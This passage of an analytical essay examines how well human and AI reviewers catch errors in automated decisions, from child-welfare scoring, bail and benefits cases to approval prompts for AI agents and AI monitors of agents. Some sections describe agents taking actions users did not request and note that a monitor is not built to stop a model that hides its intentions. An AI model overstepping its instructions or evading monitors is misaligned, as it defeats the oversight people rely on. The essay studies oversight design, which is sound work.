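The workers did take the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it was introduced, but afterward more of the investigations concerned high-scoring families. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the families whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. If they had relied only on the displayed score, families with the same score would have had the same chance of an investigation, whether or not the score was wrong. The results of the investigations supported the workers' choices, since more than half of the investigated families with understated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

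Workers were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the calls that the tool mistakenly flagged for a supervisor, compared with 66% of all the calls it flagged. They showed little sign of discounting overstated scores in the middle of the range. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a later analysis of the same fault, also found a slight automation bias when workers needed a supervisor's approval to close a case, although they overrode the tool appropriately in most cases.

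The workers didn't need to know that the score was wrong, because they had heard the call and could open the county's records, where the family history was still correct. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well, which matters for any agency whose experienced staff are retiring.

### Bail judges who overrode a working tool

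The evidence from bail decisions is less favourable to human judgment. A bail judge decides whether someone charged with a crime waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city, where an algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant. Judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases, including more than half of those in which it recommended detention.

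Some judges override because they want to release more or fewer people, which is a different matter from misjudging who is risky. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues held each judge's release rate fixed. In simplified form, they calculated

*D* = *M*(judge) − *M*(algorithm)

where *M* is the share of released defendants who miss a court date or are arrested again before their case ends. For the algorithm, it is the share that would have done so if the court had released the same number of people, starting with those the algorithm rated safest. A positive *D* means that the overrides made the decisions less accurate.

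Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of those released (20%) miss court or are arrested. If 14 of the 80 defendants the algorithm rates safest (17.5%) would have missed court or been arrested, *D* is 2.5 percentage points.

Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The researchers estimated this from similar defendants who, largely by chance, had come before more lenient judges. Without this estimate, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

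An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They had similar experience and politics to their colleagues but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

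These judges had very little information. They generally decided before the hearing, based on the same written report that the algorithm's scores came from. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes, and the judges typically asked the defendant nothing. The Allegheny workers, by contrast, had heard an account that was not used to calculate the score.

The two studies also differ in that the bail tool was working normally, while the Allegheny tool was partly broken, so human overrides could do harm in the first case and still help in the second. Suppose a reviewer's overrides add 2.4 bad outcomes per 100 cases when a tool works and prevent 20 per 100 when it is broken. The reviewer then reduces bad outcomes overall only if the tool is broken more than about 11% of the time. An agency could prevent some of the added bad outcomes by finding out when the tool is broken, instead of encouraging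 overrides all the time.

Judges also have their own reasons for following advice. In Kentucky, some bail judges received recommendations in certain cases but not others. The economist Alex Albright found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that recommendations changed decisions even when the underlying predictions did not. A judge who releases someone on a program's advice may expect less criticism if the release goes wrong, because the judge may be able to blame the program. Green fears the opposite, that agencies will blame the reviewer for the program's mistakes.

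### Advice that fits what people already think

Reviewers who don't defer to a program in general may still defer to it about certain people. In one experiment, participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert, and found no evidence of automation bias. In a second experiment, they also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction supposedly came from an algorithm or a human expert.

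When the researchers repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants, soon after the childcare benefits scandal, they again found no automation bias, and they did not find the stereotype effect either. They suspected that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, but this alertness may not last.

In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen report an experiment in which Dutch police officers received recommendations from a mock system for directing patrols. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on trust.

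Reviewers who correct a program's errors selectively can look independent in an agency's statistics. Suppose a program wrongly marks down 100 minority applicants and 100 others, and the staff correct 20 errors in the first group and 60 in the second. The statistics would show 80 overrides, but four fifths of the errors affecting minority applicants would remain. If the program and its reviewers learned from the same past decisions, they may well share the same prejudice.

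### When the same error affects many cases

Some of the evidence more closely resembles the systematic errors in Michigan and the Netherlands. In June 2017 a program that advised US immigration officers on whether to detain people stopped recommending release. Recommendations to detain became much more common, but officers became only slightly more likely to override them. Supervisors, who provided an extra layer of human review, then offset part of this resistance by more often overruling officers' decisions to release people. Officers may have understood the change as an instruction from above.

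In a randomised study also described in *AI Consilium*, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases with recommendations from a systematically biased AI. The clinicians became less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's output did not eliminate the effect. The Allegheny fault was also systematic, since one set of faulty queries affected many families, but workers there corrected for much of it. They had reliable information from outside the tool and were not instructed to accept the score.

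### What helped reviewers catch errors

The evidence is strongest that independent information helps reviewers. Reviewers in Allegheny had it, and it may also explain why some bail judges beat the algorithm. In a survey, those judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, which the algorithm did not consider. Less accurate judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race, and court data showed that they also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. More information therefore helps only reviewers who can tell which parts of it matter.

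Reviewers also need time, partly because correcting a program usually takes more work than agreeing with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. An agency creates the same problem when it makes staff write a justification for every override but not for agreement.

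Explanations are a less reliable remedy. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easier than doing the task from scratch. An explanation that a claimant earned $500 in each of 13 weeks would help a reviewer who could check the payroll records, but would only make the error look more precise to one who couldn't. Asking people to decide before they see the advice also reduces over-reliance in some experiments, though Fogliato and colleagues describe the overall results as mixed.

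Reviewers also have to be able to see a failure in order to correct it. In Allegheny the displayed scores were usually right or nearly right, and workers handled errors best when an alarming call came with a reassuring score. Many of the older studies tested tools like this one, which produced only a score or a recommendation. Language models can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer, so the reviewer may see no such mismatch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. If a tool works well for its first few months, staff may therefore learn not to look for its rare failures.

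Public scrutiny is a poor substitute for these conditions, at least for bail judges. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants, with little change in defendants' misconduct. Earlier laboratory work, by contrast, found that accountability reduced automation bias.

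Giving reviewers feedback on their own overrides is promising but largely untested in these studies. Judges learn when defendants they released commit crimes, but never learn which of the defendants they jailed would have behaved. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for serious violence while on release, the less accurate judges jailed more low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates. Regular figures on all of a judge's overrides, including estimates for the people they jailed, might be more useful than one memorable case.

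The Allegheny workers corrected for many wrong scores apparently without realising that the tool was broken. Each correction helped one family, but the database queries kept returning zeros. The county might have found the fault sooner if it had counted how often workers investigated low-scoring families and looked for what those families had in common.

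## What the cases share, where they differ, and whether they apply to AI

As in Allegheny County, reviewers in several of the administrative cases got individual decisions right, but the cause of the error remained. For review to stop a repeated error, a wrong decision must reach a reviewer, the reviewer must recognise the error and be able to change the result, and the finding must then change later decisions. The table compares the eight cases on these four conditions.

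| Case | Did wrong decisions reach a reviewer? | Did reviewers recognise the error? | Could they change the result? | Did later decisions change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security hearings | Refusals often, approvals rarely | Depended heavily on the judge | Yes, within agency policy | Seldom |
| Immigration appeals | Mostly if the person had a lawyer | Unclear from reversal rates | Yes, but with deference to the judge | Mainly through published precedents |
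| Veterans' quality review | Yes, by random sample | Far less often than the court did | No, they could only advise the judge | No appreciable improvement |
| Social Security's decision data | Yes, from appeals and samples | Yes, for departures from policy | On appeal, but not in focused reviews | Probably, by an unknown amount |
| Medicare Advantage | 11.5% of all denials | Insurers reversed 81% of appealed denials | Yes | No clear sign of it |
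| Michigan's fraud findings | 7% to 18% of findings, on appeal | Staff missed the averaging thousands of times | Yes | After almost two years |
| Robodebt | Rarely | Usually, when members considered the method | Yes, one debt at a time | After 32 months |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Rarely | Not until 2019 | Yes, though the judges thought not | Yes, once the highest court changed its mind |

None of the eight cases did well on all four conditions, and failing one was often enough to let the error continue. In Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands, a single error in each place affected thousands of people, and successful individual appeals did not end it. Court cases, political pressure, and warnings from officials and lawyers did more to end these errors.

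The main problem in the Social Security and immigration hearings was that judges disagreed with one another. An agency that replaced its judges with a single program would remove much of that disagreement, but many of the remaining mistakes would then be repeated across similar cases.

### How much can appeals correct?

The share of wrong decisions that appeals correct one by one, *c*, is

*c* = *a* × *d*

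where *a* is the appeal rate among wrong decisions and *d* is the chance that a reviewer detects the error and corrects it. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2024. If they appealed wrong denials at that same rate, perfect reviewers would correct 11.5% of the errors, and reviewers who caught half would correct less than 6%. Better reviewers could not raise the total above 11.5%.

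People may well appeal wrong denials more often than correct ones. Suppose 13% of denials are wrong, the inspector general's estimate for 2019, and people appeal 8% of the correct ones. To produce an overall rate of 11.5%, they must then appeal about 35% of the wrong ones, which still leaves about two thirds of the errors unreviewed. In the immigration courts and in Michigan, people probably appealed wrong decisions less often than correct ones, because whatever produced the wrong decision also tended to prevent the appeal. If so, the overall appeal rate overstates the share of errors that are reviewed.

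*d* also depends on the kind of error. Its average can be good even when it is zero for errors that come from a mistaken rule the reviewers share.

Low values of *a* and *d* matter less if reviewers' findings reach whoever maintains the program. Suppose a faulty program wrongly refuses 10,000 people, 11.5% of them appeal, and reviewers catch half of those errors. That makes 575 corrections. If each correction had an independent 1 in 100 chance of leading to a repair, the chance of at least one repair would be 1 − 0.99<sup>575</sup>, or more than 99%. If the findings never reached the maintainers, the chance would be zero.

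Assuming independence overstates the chance that a hundred rulings would lead to a repair, because the Robodebt department responded to adverse rulings in the same way each time.

### What a random sample would find

If 5% of an agency's decisions are wrong, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 50 errors, and a reviewer who spots a quarter of them will find 12 or 13. If she also wrongly flags 5% of the 950 sound decisions, she adds about 48 false alarms. Only about one in five of her roughly 60 flags is a real error, so someone has to check them all again.

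The second check is easier if the real errors have a common cause. Twelve flagged cases that all involve averaged wages should stand out from 48 that have nothing in common. But a reviewer who makes the same mistake will find none of these errors, even in a larger sample.

Samples can also miss rare errors. If a fault makes one decision in 200 wrong, a sample of 1,000 contains about five examples, and a reviewer who spots a quarter of such errors has a 29% chance of noticing none. She would need to review about 2,400 decisions to reduce that chance to 5%.

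Twelve corrected decisions hardly matter in a system that makes millions, so sampling mainly helps people if someone repairs the cause.

### Why AI could repeat these failures

Software lets an agency make more first decisions without hiring more staff, but it does not supply more reviewers. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, report that state unemployment agencies received up to 33 times their normal number of claims during the pandemic. One state estimated that it needed at least three times as many staff, but its staff grew by only 42%. An agency in that position has good reason to automate but few people to check the results. Ho and colleagues argue that benefit systems can't rely on a few plaintiffs to police decisions made at the speed and scale of AI.

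Reviewers may also defer to AI for the sensible reason that it is usually right. Appeal bodies defer to hearing judges partly because the judges know more about the case. Reviewers who hear that a model outperforms staff on average have a similar reason to defer, including in the cases where the model is wrong. This deference does the most harm when the model's errors are concentrated in one group, because good average performance is then poor evidence of the model's accuracy for that group.

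Reviewers also often depend on a file that the first decision-maker prepared. Michigan's staff saw the same averaged wages that MiDAS used. A language model could increase this dependence, because the same model might summarise a claimant's medical records, recommend a refusal and draft the letter. If its summary omitted the warehouse worker's latest scan, a reviewer who read only the summary would find the recommendation consistent with the evidence.

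### Why AI errors could be easier to fix

An agency can test a program by giving it the same case twice with one detail changed, which nobody can do with a human judge. For example, it can score 10,000 old applications, change only the applicants' nationality, score them again and count how many results differ. It can also look for errors before anyone complains. Ho and colleagues mention a New York City chatbot that wrongly told landlords they could reject tenants who had housing vouchers. A tester could have discovered that mistake by asking one question.

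Once the agency finds a fault in the program, it can fix every copy at once. Unlike Social Security's judges, a program has no statute protecting its independence.

This is harder with learned models because their output can vary between runs. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a language model classify software tools by what they could do, ten times each. It labeled ten clear-cut tools the same way every time, but its labels for the type of action varied for five of ten difficult tools. Re-running a borderline case once may therefore fail to reproduce an error, so an agency would have to run such cases several times. It would also have to keep the version of the model that made the original decision and all the input it received.

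A programmer can read a faulty rule, such as the instruction to divide wages by 13, and see whom it affects. A learned model may instead make errors on letters written in a certain style, or on an unusual combination of illnesses, with no single instruction causing them. The people affected may have nothing in common that an official would think to look for. Changing the model to fix those cases may cause new errors elsewhere.

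Robodebt and MiDAS also suggest that technical advantages are not enough. Both used simple arithmetic that anyone could have repeated with a calculator, and their operators could have stopped using it everywhere within days, yet both ran for almost two years or longer. Being able to reproduce and repair an error protects people only if someone has a duty to look for it, or a strong interest in doing so.

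Most of these cases involve human judgment or fixed rules rather than learned models. The Dutch risk model is the clearest exception, but it only chose whom to check. The four conditions therefore probably apply to AI better than the percentages do. People can't correct a case they never see, whether a person or an AI decided it, but the reversal rate in disability hearings doesn't predict how often people will correct a language model.

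A fair assessment would also compare the software with the staff it would assist or replace. Ho and colleagues cite official figures showing that nearly half of food assistance denials in 2023 were improper or lacked adequate notice. Software that repeats a serious error across many cases might still make fewer mistakes than that, though the same people would suffer from them every time.

### People who approve an AI agent's actions

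Newer evidence on learned models comes from AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing files, sending emails or buying tickets. Many of them ask the user for approval before a risky step. Selection into appeal is not a problem here, because every action that triggers a request for approval reaches a person. The weakness is that the person may not recognise a bad action.

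*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, reports that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic also ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

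An AI reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six that the AI reviewer had let through, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943, or 89.6%.

Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making it the default. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than people doing real work. But the fall from 17% to 5% resembles what one would expect from a caseworker late in a long shift, and more than a thousand human checks produced only six extra catches.

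The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than the experiment is, because even a careful reviewer approves nearly all requests when nearly all of them are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar automatic reviewer for Codex, the AI company OpenAI's programming agent, approves about 99% of the requests it reviews. Claude Code users do reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, perhaps because they find a plan easier to judge than a single command.

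People did better in Yan's experiment, in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those. They spent about 142 seconds on all 18 prompts, or eight seconds each. The prompts were few and in plain language, and more than a third concerned unrequested actions, which is probably far more than in ordinary use. Some of the unrequested actions were also fairly welcome. For example, 30 of 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

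Another group in the experiment set standing rules in advance, such as never letting the assistant delete anything. Yan found that this group blocked a smaller share of the unrequested activity than people asked to approve each action, by about 20 percentage points. Of the group's 140 rules, 114 were "ask me", and when the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. Participants reported a strong sense of control under every arrangement, so an agency should not treat its reviewers' confidence as evidence that they are catching errors.

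Some harmful actions look harmless on their own. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a file, and several steps later it asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a user who sees only the last request has no reason to refuse.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers a mix of requests of this kind, more obvious violations and legitimate requests, and varied what the prompt displayed.

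| What the prompt displayed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to make the consequence clear | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The further gain from arranging it well could have been due to chance. Even with the best display, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half of the requests they saw were unsafe. Reviewers would probably be less alert with real agents, where unsafe requests are much rarer.

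Real approval prompts often give too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 31 of the 290 reports it analyses partly to prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. The paper also links 80 reports to users who let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session.

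People may also become less careful as they get used to an agent. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% from people's earliest reviews to their latest. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that probably includes a longer wait in the queue.

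The agents may have written better code by then, in which case approving more of it was reasonable. Yu and colleagues could not measure the code's quality directly, but they found that approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. This makes a general loosening of standards less likely and is compatible with better AI code. However, software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time.

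### AI as the second reviewer

Since people miss so much, companies have begun using a second AI to do the checking. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect at OpenAI with 10,000 actions by its agent, of which 720 needed permission to go beyond the agent's normal limits. The AI reviewer refused seven of these, and the agent found a safer alternative for four, leaving three for a person to deal with. In a test on artificial cases in which an agent went too far, the reviewer refused 90.3%. OpenAI warns that people have misled the reviewer, and that it is not designed to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

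An AI reviewer has a clear advantage where human reviewers miss errors because their attention lapses. In Anthropic's test, the AI reviewer's performance did not fall as sessions got longer. But a rested expert would recognise a dangerous command, and these tests do not show what happens when the first AI and its reviewer share a misunderstanding.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often AI models make the same mistakes when they judge which of two answers is better. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time. They made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

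Suppose two such models are each wrong in 8% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.64% of cases, and the second model would catch 92% of the first one's mistakes. If both are wrong 7.7 times as often as that, or in about 4.9% of cases, the second model catches only about 38% of the first one's mistakes.

The same study estimates how many independent judges a group is worth:

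*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. For the three models *ρ* was 0.56, so their combined votes were worth about 1.4 independent judges. If an agency reported unanimous approval by three AI reviewers, the public would have much less reason to feel reassured than it might seem.

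Choosing models from different companies may not help much. In this test, leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find more overlap between models from the same developer, but also among more accurate models, which an agency would want to use. A group of six leading models was worth 1.9 independent judges, and adding weaker models raised that to 3.8. But a majority vote of the three best models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed group.

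A different type of AI judge does not necessarily avoid the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built to make decisions and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Some of these may not be real errors, because the human raters whose answers were treated as correct sometimes disagreed or followed unwritten conventions.

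A different model can still find errors that the first one misses. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing. Two reviews by the model that produced the work found 42.7% of them, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. The second model may have helped because it was independent or because it was a better reviewer, since two reviews by it alone did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. The best models have improved since then and would probably find more of the planted errors, but the correlation results suggest that better models do not automatically make more independent mistakes.

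These results suggest that AI reviewers, like appeals, are better at catching random errors than systematic ones, because a second model that had learned the same wrong rule would tend to confirm the first model's mistakes. Giving the second model different evidence, such as an employer's payroll records, might help more than choosing a different company's model. Independent information helped the Allegheny workers, though none of these studies tests this with AI reviewers.

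### Which designs does the evidence support?

Random audits have the best record for measuring how many decisions are wrong, as in Medicare Advantage. Martin and colleagues add that regular sampling keeps staff in practice, so that someone can still do the work without the software. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) has recommended that states regularly review a sample of Medicaid denials, as the federal government already does each year for Medicare Advantage.

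The failure of the veterans' quality review suggests that auditors should be independent of the people whose score is at stake, and should look for more than undebatable errors. An agency should also compare the auditors' findings with those of a court or another outside reviewer.

Planted test cases measure *d*, the chance of detection, which ordinary records don't show. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes giving reviewers realistic proposals that contain a material error, and blocking the action before it can do harm. It also proposes collecting approval times and rejection rates as evidence that human approval is more than a formality. Anthropic's experiment used a similar method. The method needs few cases. If reviewers catch 14 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 7% and 21%, which is precise enough to show that they are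 not an adequate safeguard.

But planted cases contain only errors that the designers already recognise. If the Dutch benefits office had written a test for judges, it would have marked the all-or-nothing rule as correct. There is also little evidence here on whether regular testing makes reviewers more careful in their other cases.

Automatic outside review is valuable because people seldom ask for it. In Medicaid, where patients generally have to request it, Healthcare Dive reports that only 5% of upheld denials went to an external medical review, and KFF's *New OIG Report Examines Prior Authorization Denials in Medicaid MCOs* reports that 2% went to a state hearing. Medicare Advantage makes the review automatic, but only for patients who begin an appeal. An agency using AI could also audit its unappealed refusals by sending a random share of them to the outside reviewer.

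Published reversal rates are much less useful by themselves. KFF found that insurers' figures were hard to find and usually omitted the number of appeals. An insurer that reports a reversal rate of 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none. Counts of decisions, appeals and reversals for each type of service would make the figures more informative. According to KFF, the government is testing the collection of more detailed data from Medicare Advantage plans in 2026 and expects to extend it to all of them in 2027.

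Publishing the reasons for reversals probably does more than publishing the rate, because other people can use the reasons in their own cases.

A duty to correct all similar cases would help the most people, but it is the least tested of these designs. Michigan re-examined fraud findings that nobody had appealed and reversed about 44,000 of them, roughly nine times the number of cases that appeals had resolved. The Australian and Dutch governments also compensated people who had never won a case. All three governments acted late and under outside pressure, so these cases show what mass correction can achieve but not how well a standing duty would work.

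With AI, part of the work could be routine. The agency would store the information behind each decision and the version of the model that made it. After a reviewer found a repeated error, engineers would repair the model and run the old cases through both versions. Staff would then examine the cases whose result changed and contact the people affected. They would still need to decide which cases count as similar, and a bad repair could miss some victims. The duty would also have to cover cases the agency concedes, or the agency could escape it by settling.
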